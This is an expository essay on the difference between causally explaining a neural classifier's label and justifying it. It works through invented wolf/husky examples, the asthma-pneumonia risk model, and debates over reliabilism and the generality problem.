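# From causal explanation to justification in neural classifiers

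## What is the difference between explaining a label and justifying it?

A neural classifier is a trained network that maps an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, to one label from a fixed set. Employers, lenders and doctors act on such labels, and the people affected often want to know why they got the label they did. That question can have two meanings, which *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) illustrates with two sentences about a Western Grebe, a North American water bird. The first, "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation", describes a step in the network's computation. A filter is a pattern detector inside the network, and its activation is the number it produces for a given image. The second sentence gives a visible feature of the bird as the reason, that it "has red eyes".

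Even if the filter sentence is true, it is little help to someone who doubts that the bird is a grebe. The eye sentence gives the doubter something to check, first in the photograph and then in a field guide. It also mentions a detail that distinguishes the grebe from a Laysan albatross. Hendricks and colleagues point out that a description of a large bird on the water with a white neck and a black back, though accurate for the grebe, would fit the albatross too. But the eye sentence contains no information about the network. The eye could be red, and red eyes could be a distinguishing feature of grebes, even if the pixels around the eye had no effect on the label. The system that Hendricks and colleagues built writes sentences like the eye sentence.

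Researchers in artificial intelligence have drawn this distinction for decades, but they still have no agreed usage, as *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) observes. Many early expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules, explained a conclusion by putting their rules into words. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), this proved inadequate, and developers began to add justifications, arguments for why a particular decision was made. The same review warns that a justification can become mere persuasion. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) adopts a definition on which a justification tells people why a decision is good, and need not describe how the system reached it. Muralidharan and Savulescu use "justifiability" for an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct, and argue that this serves fairness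 and trust better than openness about its inner workings. Here a *causal explanation* is an account of which features, components or steps made the classifier output this label. A *justification* is a set of considerations showing that the label is correct, or well supported, for this input.

### From input to label

A common kind of image classifier cuts a photograph into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called its activation vector. Successive layers of the network transform these lists. The last stage computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights over many labelled examples until the right labels tend to get the highest scores. The many numbers inside the network have no predefined meaning. The bird classifier that Hendricks and colleagues used condenses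 each photograph into 8,192 numbers before choosing among 200 species, and it chooses correctly 84% of the time.

A causal explanation can cite causes at several stages of this process. In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) imagines a job applicant, Nora, whom a hiring algorithm rejects, and distinguishes the training data, the learning process, the learned function, the features that represent Nora's CV, and the output. At each stage, one can ask whether a difference there would have changed the outcome. Most explanation methods focus on the late stages, namely the learned function and the features of the particular case.

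To find out whether a feature made a difference, researchers change one feature or component, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the output changes. They can intervene on the input or inside the network. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) did both with a classifier of aircraft types, blurring patches of the photograph in one test and suppressing internal features in the other, and measured how the label scores changed.

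To intervene inside the network, researchers need a way to change one pattern at a time, but a single number in an activation vector usually contributes to many patterns. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Ideally, each remaining entry corresponds to one recognisable property. They converted the vector to this form and recorded what the conversion lost. Then they changed one entry, converted the list back, and restored what was lost so that the autoencoder's errors would not mix with the change under test. Finally, they ran the rest of the classifier on the result. When they turned down an entry that seemed to stand for blue feathers in a photograph of a blue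 jay, the label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage.

It is uncertain what the entry in that result stands for, because researchers usually name an entry by looking at the images that activate it most, and those images may share several properties, such as a colour and a texture. The changed label shows that the entry matters to the classifier, but not which of these properties it stands for. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow this down by converting the altered activations back into pictures, so that a person can see what the intervention changed. They then had a language model guess which of two new images would activate an entry more strongly, a test where chance is 50%. On one set of bird photographs, with one of the two networks they studied, the model was right 73.0% of the time when it had seen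 examples of high and low activation, and 74.8% when it had also seen the reconstructed pictures. On a set of everyday images, adding the reconstructed pictures lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.9% to 76.2%. A name such as "blue feathers" is therefore a hypothesis, and an explanation that uses it is uncertain too.

### Reasons, and believing for a reason

Philosophers distinguish *normative reasons* from *motivating reasons*. A normative reason counts in favour of an action or a belief, whether or not it moved anyone. A motivating reason is the consideration on which an agent acted or based a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be the minister's motivating reason. A corrupt minister might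 introduce the same tax because it helps her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity would still be just as strong a reason for the tax, but it would not be her reason for introducing it.

Some explanations of what people do cite neither a reason that motivates them nor a reason that favours the act. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but her supposed infidelity is what motivates him. It never happened, and nothing favours the killing. The activation of filter 2 resembles Othello's belief in one respect, because citing it can explain an outcome without giving any reason in favour of that outcome.

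Normative reasons also have weights. *The Explanation View* (Logins, 2022) describes a parent whose looming deadline is a reason to stay at home and work, but whose children are waiting to be picked up, which is a stronger reason to leave. The deadline is still a reason to stay, even though it is outweighed. Similarly, a white neck can be evidence for the label "Western Grebe" while the shape of the bill is stronger evidence against it, so one good reason for a label does not make the label well supported.

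Beliefs involve a further distinction between having good support for a claim and believing it because of that support. Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* introduces it with two jurors who sit through the same trial, have the same strong evidence of guilt, and correctly believe the defendant guilty. Miss Knowit believes this because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. The claim has *propositional justification* for both jurors, since both have good support for it, but only Miss Knowit's belief has *doxastic justification*, because it is based on that support.

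Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason. On causal theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* surveys, the reason has to cause the belief in an appropriate way. Even then, the belief may not be justified. Turri describes a juror who infers the defendant's guilt from the motive, the threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints, but who takes these facts to be good evidence only because of how she reads her tea leaves. Her belief rests on good evidence, but she has used that evidence badly. Silva, in *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*, questions whether a justified belief must be based on its supporting reasons at all. A classifier may well have no beliefs, so "doxastic justification" applies to it only by analogy. It means that the classifier outputs the label because of a feature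 that really supports it.

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it describes what produced the output, and *plausible* to the degree that it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often conflate the two. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words whenever a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will trust the sensible-looking highlights, so they will make better decisions with the program than without it, even though the highlights do not describe how the classifier works. A better test of faithfulness is to intervene on the input by erasing the words that an explanation ranks highest, then see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass every such test, and they want faithfulness measured by degrees.

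Neither property amounts to justification. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) cites a definition by the researcher Camburu, with an explicit warning that a faithful explanation describes the model's decision process but may not supply a correct argument for the answer. An explanation can therefore be accurate even when the model's grounds are bad. Kasirzadeh makes much the same complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered to the output. They may show how an algorithm arrived at a prediction, but they don't show why anyone should trust it.

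### An invented wolf classifier

All of these distinctions can be seen at work in a classifier small enough to check by hand. It is invented, and far simpler than any real network. (Its subject comes from a real experiment with wolves and huskies in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).) It takes two inputs, snow and a certain shape of snout, each worth 1 if it is present in the photograph and 0 if it is absent, and computes

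score = 3 · snow + 1 · snout − 2.

The classifier labels a photograph "wolf" if the score is positive and "husky" otherwise. We assume that every wolf has the snout shape and no husky does. Snow is a *spurious feature* because it was associated with wolves in the training photographs but is not good evidence of a wolf in general.

A photograph of a wolf with the right snout, standing in snow, scores 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, so the label is "wolf". Removing only the snow lowers the score to −1 and flips the label to "husky". If only the snout is removed, the score is 1 and the label stays "wolf". With only two inputs, we can list every case.

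| Snow | Snout | Score | Label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | wolf | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wolf | no |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | husky | no |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | husky | yes |

In every row, the snow determines the label. The snout always changes the score by one point, which is never enough to move it across zero, so it affects the score but not the label. Anyone explaining this classifier therefore has to specify whether they are explaining the score or the label.

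The label on the original photograph is true, and the snout is an excellent normative reason for it when combined with a *linking premise*, a statement about the subject matter explaining why the feature is evidence for the label. Here the linking premise is that only wolves have such snouts. "Wolf" is therefore propositionally justified for anyone who can see the snout and knows this about wolves. But the classifier would have output "wolf" without the snout, and would not have done so without the snow. Like Miss Not, it has good evidence available, but its label depends on something else. "It is a wolf because of its snout" would be a plausible explanation to give a visitor and a good argument about the animal, but an unfaithful account of the classifier's output. Citing the snow would explain the output faithfully without supporting the label.

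If we swap the two weights, so that the snout counts 3 and the snow 1, the same photograph still scores 2 and still gets the label "wolf". But now removing the snout flips the label and removing the snow does not. The output for this photograph is therefore the same whether the classifier depends on the snout, which is a real mark of a wolf, or on the snow. The two classifiers would differ on a husky in the snow. The original would score it 1 and wrongly label it "wolf", while the altered one would score it −1 and label it correctly.

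### The label, the classifier and the action

"Is it justified?" can be a question about this label, about reliance on this classifier, or about an action that someone takes because of the label, and the answers can differ. In a park where wolves keep to the snowfields and huskies live in a village without snow, the invented classifier would make no mistakes. A ranger who had checked its record there would have some grounds for relying on it, even though the label never depends on an animal's snout. It is harder to say whether that record also justifies the individual label. Whether the ranger should close a footpath because of the label depends on the consequences of closing it and on what a wolf might do. A one-in-ten chance of a wolf could justify closing the path even though it is far too low to justify the label "wolf".

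The literature does not always separate explaining a label from justifying it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reserve "justification" for the use of a model as a whole, across everyone it might affect, and distinguish it from a challenge to one past decision. They divide justification into an epistemic part, which concerns whether the model's output is reliable, and a moral part, which includes fairness, legitimacy and people's well-being. They regard reliability as something like a precondition for the moral part, because a model that is often wrong can hardly be fair. In their view, developers and deploying institutions have to show that the model is reliable, while a person who contests a decision has to find the error in it. They also note Dishaw's opposing view that justifying an algorithmic decision has to include the reasons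 for that particular decision.

*Why Should I Trust You?* describes a doctor whose software predicts flu and lists the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can use the list to decide whether to accept this prediction. Deciding whether to rely on the software for the next hundred patients requires other evidence about the model, such as how often it has been right. What to prescribe also depends on side effects and the patient's wishes. The following sections mainly address the narrowest of these questions, whether this label is justified for this input. They discuss reliance and action where an argument for the label depends on them.

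## Why does a complete causal account not settle whether a label is justified?

The invented wolf classifier's formula describes its whole mechanism and gives the label for every possible photograph, but it contains no facts about wolves. Someone who had only the formula could predict every label without knowing which labels were right. A real network may have millions of weights instead of three numbers, but a full list of them would leave out the same facts.

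In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan disputes the common view that machine learning has a "black box problem", meaning that users cannot understand how an algorithm reaches its categorisations. She argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical property makes an algorithm interpretable. She also argues that people who call for interpretation often want it for some further purpose, such as obtaining a justification or an assurance that the algorithm does not discriminate. Interpreting the algorithm is one way to pursue these ends, but other ways may involve nothing like an interpretation. In her view, people who call the lack of interpretation "the problem" mistake one possible solution for the problem itself and overlook the alternatives.

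Krishnan's claim that justification need not wait for interpretation fits the case of a birdwatcher who points to the grebe's red eyes. The wolf formula illustrates a further claim, that even if we had a causal account, it would not settle whether a label is justified.

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, agrees with Krishnan that most research on explainable AI is meant to help people assess whether an automated decision is justified. The legal scholar Pauline Kim puts more weight on interpretability itself. In a passage that Selbst and Barocas (2018) quote in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, she argues that people cannot begin to debate whether a model's grounds are acceptable unless the model is interpretable. The two positions are compatible, since a birdwatcher can support a label without knowing the classifier's grounds, but a rejected job applicant who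 suspects improper grounds has to find out what they were.

### Causes and reasons

Sellars gives a well-known argument for keeping description and justification apart in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He rejected the theory that all empirical knowledge rests on bare sensations. A baby, he argued, can have a sensation of a red triangle without seeing that anything is red and triangular, so the sensation may be necessary for the knowledge but does not amount to it. Sellars called it a "radical mistake" to think that facts about knowledge could be analysed completely into facts of other kinds. He compared it to the so-called naturalistic fallacy in ethics, the attempt to define goodness in purely natural terms. McDowell, in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, quotes the best-known statement of the view, which is that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space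 of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it empirically.

"Filter 2 has a high activation" is a description in Sellars's sense. "This label is well supported" is a claim about the reasons for the label, and describing more activations cannot establish it. Sellars was writing about human knowledge, and a classifier may know nothing, but people who repeat its labels are making claims they may have to justify. His view is disputed. Reliabilists, for example, hold that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs, a fact that can be described without mentioning reasons.

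Causes and reasons can be connected, though Sellars's distinction might suggest otherwise. Many philosophers denied the connection in human action until Donald Davidson argued against them in 1963. A woman might have two reasons to walk to work, to save the bus fare and to get some exercise, but walk only to save the fare. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains, he held that only a causal account can say why the fare, and not the exercise, is her reason for walking. The reason she acted on is the one that caused her to act. The same consideration can therefore both favour an action and cause it. Likewise, in the version of the wolf classifier with the weights swapped, the snout both produces the label and supports it.

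Davidson later raised a difficulty for his own view. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go, and they cause his hand to open, but he lets go by accident and not for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and Davidson despaired of specifying in general terms how a reason must cause an action for someone to act for that reason.

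A classifier could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose that wolves have pale snouts, and that a component of the network that usually responds to snow also responds to the pale snout. If researchers blur the snout, the label changes from "wolf" to "husky". The label therefore depends on the snout, which is excellent evidence that the animal is a wolf. Yet the same component would respond to a husky lying on a white blanket. To discover this, the researchers have to find out what the component responds to, as well as which part of the photograph changed the label.

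### An argument in four premises

The following scheme reconstructs what someone would have to show to get from a causal explanation of a label to a justification of it. None of the authors above sets it out in this form.

1. The label depended on feature F.
2. F corresponds to a real property of the thing classified.
3. That property is good evidence for the label in this population (the linking premise).
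4. Nothing known defeats the inference.

If all four are true, the label is well supported, and the classifier output it because of something that supports it.

Interventions can establish premise 1. They also help with premise 2, which says that a feature inside the network tracks something outside it. In the case of the pale muzzle, premise 2 fails if F is the component that researchers have named "snout", because that component responds to pale patches in general. The same doubt applies to the entry that seemed to stand for a blue jay's blue feathers. Premise 3 is about the world, and evidence for it has to come from the study of wolves, birds or patients. Premise 4 may fail because other evidence outweighs the property, as when the shape of a bill counts against "Western Grebe", or because the usual link doesn't hold in this particular case. For example, a ranger who learns that a film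 crew has fitted a husky with a false snout can no longer argue from the snout, even though the premise about snouts in general still holds.

Premises 2 to 4 would justify the label without premise 1, and they are all the birdwatcher needs. They correspond to propositional justification. Adding premise 1, which connects that support to the classifier's output, gives the analogue of doxastic justification.

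In the original wolf classifier, F is snow. Removing the snow flips the label, so premise 1 is true. The snow input is 1 exactly when there is snow in the photograph, so premise 2 is true as well, provided that the thing classified is the whole scene and not just the animal. Premise 3 depends on how often wolves and huskies appear in snow. Suppose that the training set had 100 photographs of each animal, with snow in 90 of the wolf photographs and 10 of the husky photographs. A feature changes the odds of a label by a simple rule:

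odds of wolf given snow = prior odds of wolf × (share of wolves in snow ÷ share of huskies in snow).

The training set has equal numbers of wolves and huskies, so the prior odds of a wolf are 1 and the odds given snow are 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. An animal in snow is a wolf nine times out of ten. If the classifier is then used in a mountain valley with as many sled dogs as wolves, where snow appears in 90% of the photographs of each, the odds given snow are 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, the same as the prior odds. Premise 3 is false there, so the argument for "wolf" fails even when the animal is a wolf.

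The classifier has the same weights in both places, and any intervention on a given photograph would have the same result. The causal account of how it computes a label is therefore the same in both, yet snow is good evidence in one place and no evidence in the other, so that account cannot settle premise 3. Adding the history of training would not help, because it would explain the large weight on snow by citing the training photographs, which were not taken in the valley. A causal account that also covered where wolves and huskies live would help with premise 3, but it would no longer be an account of the classifier alone.

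Sometimes no single feature satisfies premise 1. If snow and snout each counted 3, the photograph of the wolf in snow would score 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. Removing either one would lower the score to 1 and leave the label "wolf" unchanged, but removing both would change the label. F is then "snow or snout", and it would be a mistake to cite the snout alone and claim its full strength as evidence. Every wolf has the snout and no husky does, so "snow or snout" is true of every wolf and of every husky in snow. In the training set, the odds that an animal with this feature is a wolf are 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. In the valley they are 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, so the probability that the animal is a wolf is only 53%.

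### Asthma and pneumonia

In one medical case, researchers could see what a prediction depended on but needed other information to assess that dependence. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One program in the project learned explicit rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that these patients died less often than others. Without that care, they would have been in much greater danger.

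The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They never observed the asthma pattern directly in the networks, but inferred that networks trained on the same data must have learned it. They knew of ways to fix that fault, but worried more that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody would notice.

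Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model whose workings a person can inspect. It is not a neural network. It adds up separate contributions from the patient's features and from some pairs of features:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + contributions from pairs.

A formula then converts the total into a probability of death. A total of about −2.2 means a risk of 10%, and a total of 0 means 50%. A graph for each feature shows how much any value of that feature raises or lowers the total. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and the model used 46 features. It scored 0.857 on a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, against 0.843 for logistic regression, a simpler standard method. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 46-feature model, too, had learned that asthma lowers risk.

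Premise 1 was plain from the graph, and premise 2 was true of any patient with a correct medical record. Assessing premise 3 required knowledge that the model did not contain. The graph looked wrong to doctors because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Explaining it required knowing how hospitals treat patients with asthma. None of the 46 features recorded whether a patient had been in intensive care, so even a perfect account of the model could not have included the care that had lowered the risk. Experts could then set the asthma contribution to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the score.

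Whether premise 3 is false in this case depends on what "low risk" means. Asthma was good evidence for "low risk" if it means that the patient is unlikely to die given the care such patients usually receive, but evidence against it if it means that the patient would be safe at home. Caruana (2022) similarly says in lecture slides that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. The same output can therefore be well supported as an answer to an insurer's question but badly supported as an answer to a doctor's.

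The model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive care was again responsible, but they called for further investigation. The graph for age had small jumps at 67 and 86. The first might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second might reflect doctors treating the very old differently, or it might be an accident of the model. The researchers could see the exact shape of the curve but could not tell which explanation was right. They warned readers not to interpret the graphs causally because, although the graphs accurately show how the model makes its predictions, those predictions rest on correlations among patients.

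### Inscrutable and non-intuitive models

Selbst and Barocas call a model *inscrutable* when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can inspect them in practice, and *nonintuitive* when people can see the rules but cannot understand why they should hold. In this case, the neural networks of the 1990s were inscrutable, while the jump at 86 is closer to nonintuitive. Better explanation methods can reduce inscrutability, and so help with premise 1, but even a model simple enough to run through in one's head may still rely on relationships that nobody understands.

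According to Selbst and Barocas, people usually get from a description of a model to a judgement about it by intuition. They use what they already know to explain why a feature makes sense or why it is a mistake. This worked for asthma because its connection with pneumonia is obvious. If the model had instead rated patients with skin cancer as lower risk, an expert would have no ready explanation. It would be wrong to dismiss the pattern for that reason alone, since machine learning is valuable partly because it finds true patterns that nobody expected.

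People can also come up with an intuitive story too easily. Selbst and Barocas describe an experiment in which a classifier separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. While writing about it, they disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow and had to look it up. They suggest that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped. Whether or not there is a convincing story about a feature is therefore only weak evidence about whether premise 3 is true.

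Selbst and Barocas find two default rules in the literature for handling patterns that nobody can explain. Technical researchers tend to remove patterns that are obviously wrong and keep the rest, while some legal scholars would keep only those that are obviously right. Neither rule establishes whether a strange pattern is sound. Requiring models to use only causal relationships would not solve this problem, because causes can be just as surprising as correlations. Selbst and Barocas propose looking beyond the model to the process that produced it, and requiring developers to document their aims, their data and the alternatives they rejected. Such records could help with premise 3, for example by showing that the training data came from patients who had already received treatment. But documentation cannot by itself establish that a feature is good evidence, because someone still has to find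 out what happens to similar patients without that treatment.

### Can deep networks have causal explanations at all?

The scheme assumes that premise 1 is sometimes available. Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a causal explanation of a deep network is probably impossible. He considers an account of causation on which we learn what causes an outcome by changing one thing "surgically", so that any effect on the outcome comes only through that change. He argues that the nodes of a deep network are too numerous and too closely connected for anyone to disentangle one node's value from the others.

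This is too pessimistic about interventions, since an experimenter can overwrite a single value inside a network, much as in the blue jay experiment. Grimsley is more convincing when he says that no person could grasp the complete pattern of dependence among the nodes. But Premise 1 requires much less, since it concerns one label and the feature or combination of features that made the difference.

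Philosophers also disagree about whether complexity limits explanation. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez discusses an argument by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes. He replies that this is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, and false if it means a true description that someone can always give. He argues partly that many different settings of the weights would give equally accurate predictions, so nobody can verify which setting produced the output. That may be true for outsiders, but a developer who has the network's file can read every weight. Páez also argues that even with all the weights in view, it may be unclear how they relate to the original input. This objection is harder to answer, and if it holds, premise 1 will often be partial or uncertain.

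Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, objects to the word "causal" itself. A chip in a particular computer has causes and effects, but the classifier it runs is a mathematical function that could run on any suitable machine, and he argues that, strictly speaking, a function contains no causes. Its output still depends on its input, in the sense that a different input could have given a different output, and he thinks explanations of this dependence can work much as causal explanations do. Premise 1 requires only that the label depended on F, so it holds even if we don't call that dependence causal. We can calculate that the wolf classifier would have scored −1 without the snow, but we can't learn from that calculation where huskies live.

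Grimsley himself comes close to this point when he considers mathematical explanations of deep networks. He observes that someone who asks how a network tells strawberries from bananas is asking about the actual difference between the two fruits as well as the network's internal operations.

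## Can a record of accuracy justify a label without an account of the mechanism?

The four-premise argument starts from a feature, such as the snout, and requires someone to know why that feature is good evidence. A ranger who knows nothing about snouts or neural networks might still know that the classifier labelled 99 of the last 100 animals correctly. People rely on many instruments this way. Most couldn't explain how a digital thermometer works, but they believe the reading because thermometers are usually right.

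The reliabilist view mentioned earlier builds on this idea. In *process reliabilism*, the version Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, points out that on this theory it matters little how much the believer knows about the process or what reasons she could give. A child who sees a dog in good light is justified in believing a dog is there, even if she knows nothing about retinas. Likewise, a ranger who believes the label "wolf" is justified if the classifier is reliable, whatever happens inside it.

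Strictly, the ranger would be justified even if he had never looked at the classifier's record. But to justify the label to a colleague who doubted it, someone would have to cite that record.

A record of accuracy fits the four-premise scheme if we treat the classifier's output itself as the evidence, like a thermometer reading. We then don't need premise 1, because we don't have to find the feature behind the label, and premise 2 requires only that the classifier output "wolf". The linking premise becomes "when this classifier outputs 'wolf' in this population, the animal usually is a wolf", and the record supports it. The record doesn't settle premise 4, because something known about this photograph may make an error likely. This argument can give the label propositional justification, but without premise 1 it can't give the analogue of doxastic justification.

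### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018) applied reliabilism to computer simulations, calling the view computational reliabilism, and Durán and Jongsma (2021) extended it to medical AI. In the version that Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) give in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, a person is justified in accepting a program's output as adequate for a task if and only if the program is reliable for that task. For predictions, "adequate" mainly means accurate. Reliability is a property of the process across many uses, so a reliable process can still sometimes produce a wrong output.

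*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote 2023) lists the four kinds of evidence of reliability that Durán and Jongsma accept. The first is verification and validation, which covers checks on the program itself (sometimes including proved bounds on its errors) and comparisons of its outputs with real data. The others are robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) sorts a longer list into technical performance, scientific practice and social scrutiny. Scientific practice includes whether the program's categories make sense to experts in the field, and social scrutiny includes debate and attempts to replicate results.

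Durán compares this with trust in a microscope. That trust rests on the laws of optics used to build the microscope, the observer's knowledge, and a scientific community that can accept or reject the observer's reports. So even in his own example, knowledge of how the instrument works is part of the evidence, although nobody has to trace the light behind each observation.

He also insists that reliability is a propensity, not just a past success rate. A reliable program would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases if they arose. Causal knowledge is therefore more relevant than it first appears, because a record covers only cases that did arise, and knowing what a label depends on can help predict whether the program would be right in others.

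The strongest test of the view is a face classifier that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016. They trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to label people as criminals or non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on the ranking measure used for the pneumonia models, which is the probability that a randomly chosen face from the criminal group gets a higher criminality score than a randomly chosen face from the other group. Durán misreads this as meaning that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly. The result was still far better than chance. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that the original pattern was not an accident of training.

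Durán nevertheless calls the classifier unreliable, because what counts as a crime depends on law and society, and the network had no connection to accepted knowledge about either. He writes that Wu and Zhang have no justification for calling someone a criminal from facial traits alone, however accurately the network sorts photographs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only reliability matters. Ferrario and colleagues describe expert knowledge and the other indicators as evidence that a process is reliable. If the indicators are only evidence, a face classifier that stayed accurate on new people in new places would be reliable, whatever criminologists thought of it. If Durán would reject its labels even then, he is asking for something like premise 3, a reason why faces should be evidence of crime.

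Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot provide the justification that they attribute to reliability. In a passage that Buijsman quotes, they object that a tool for displaying the inner workings of an opaque classifier may be just as opaque, so its user would need a second tool to show that the first is right, and so on without end. Buijsman replies that most such tools are not opaque, and that a heatmap or a counterfactual explanation can correctly describe part of a classifier's behaviour even though it leaves much unexplained. His reply is convincing for simple interventions, since someone who blurs the snout and watches the label change does not need a second tool to interpret the first. The objection is stronger against explanations that use a sparse autoencoder, which is itself a trained network.

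Grote objects instead that computational reliabilism is too vague to guide anyone, because it sets no standard for how accurate or robust a medical model has to be. Durán and Jongsma define a reliable model as one that is more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model that slightly improved on a very poor predecessor would qualify. Grote also describes a network for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training, but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting there. Durán accepts that a program may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He reports that it succeeded in the United States, but that only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark matched local doctors' judgements.

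### Which rate applies to a wolf on grass?

If reliability can differ between hospitals, it can also differ between patients in the same hospital. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman are the best-known critics of reliabilism to raise it. Every belief comes from a process that belongs to many types at once, such as "seeing", "seeing at dusk" and "seeing a distant animal at dusk". These types have different success rates, and reliabilists have to say which one determines whether the belief is justified.

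Suppose that a larger network behaves much like the invented wolf classifier, and that its developers test it on 1,000 photographs, half of wolves and half of huskies. In 900 of these the background is the usual one, snow for a wolf and grass for a husky, and the network is right 99% of the time. In the other 100 the backgrounds are swapped, and it is right only 20% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

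(900 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.20) ÷ 1,000 = (891 + 20) ÷ 1,000 = 91.1%.

Now the network labels a photograph of a wolf on grass "wolf", which happens to be correct. If the usual and the swapped photographs are each split evenly between the two animals, and the error rates are the same for both animals, the reliability of the process that produced the label depends on how we describe the case.

| The photograph as one of … | How often the label is right |
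|---|---|
| all the test photographs | 91.1% |
| all photographs taken on grass | 91.1% |
| photographs on grass that the network labels "wolf" | about 69% |
| photographs of wolves on grass | 20% |
| copies of this very photograph | 100% |

The third figure comes from the odds rule used earlier. On grass there is one wolf for every nine huskies, so the prior odds of a wolf are 1/9. The network labels 20% of the wolves on grass "wolf" but only 1% of the huskies, so a "wolf" label multiplies the odds by 20. This gives odds of 20/9, or a probability of about 69%.

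Each row creates a difficulty for anyone citing the record. The first row ignores the grass, which anyone can see. The 20% in the fourth row best describes the network's weakness, but only someone who already knows that the animal is a wolf can apply it, and that person doesn't need the label. The last row makes reliability useless as a test, because the network always gives the same photograph the same label, so every correct label would count as perfectly reliable. The 69% figure is the best of the five for a ranger who can see the grass and the label but cannot identify the animal.

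Causal knowledge helps developers find such a figure. If they had sorted their test photographs by camera or time of day, they might have found an accuracy of about 91% in every group and concluded that the network was equally reliable everywhere. If they intervene by removing the snow and the label flips, they have a reason to sort the photographs by both animal and background. They then find that accuracy is 99% in some groups and 20% in others.

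It also helps them predict what will happen elsewhere. In the mountain valley described earlier, there are as many sled dogs as wolves, and snow appears in 90% of the photographs of each. If the error rates for each combination of animal and background stay the same, the network will be right about 91.1% of the wolves there, but about only

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 99% = 27.9%

of the huskies. Its overall accuracy will fall to 59.5%. Someone with only the original record would expect 91.1%. Someone who also knew that the label depends on snow, and where the valley's animals live, could predict the fall before anyone had checked a single photograph there.

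Grote makes a related argument about medicine. He says that to judge whether a model's accuracy will carry over to new conditions, developers have to know which variables it uses and how they interact, as well as facts outside the model, such as changes in the patient population. He cites a study of networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Grote is mainly concerned with the move from one setting to another and does not derive an accuracy rate for individual patients. But the same knowledge would help a doctor decide whether a patient with an unusual shoulder position resembles those the model classified correctly. Grote adds that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new conditions, and that a large and varied enough training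 set might also achieve this.

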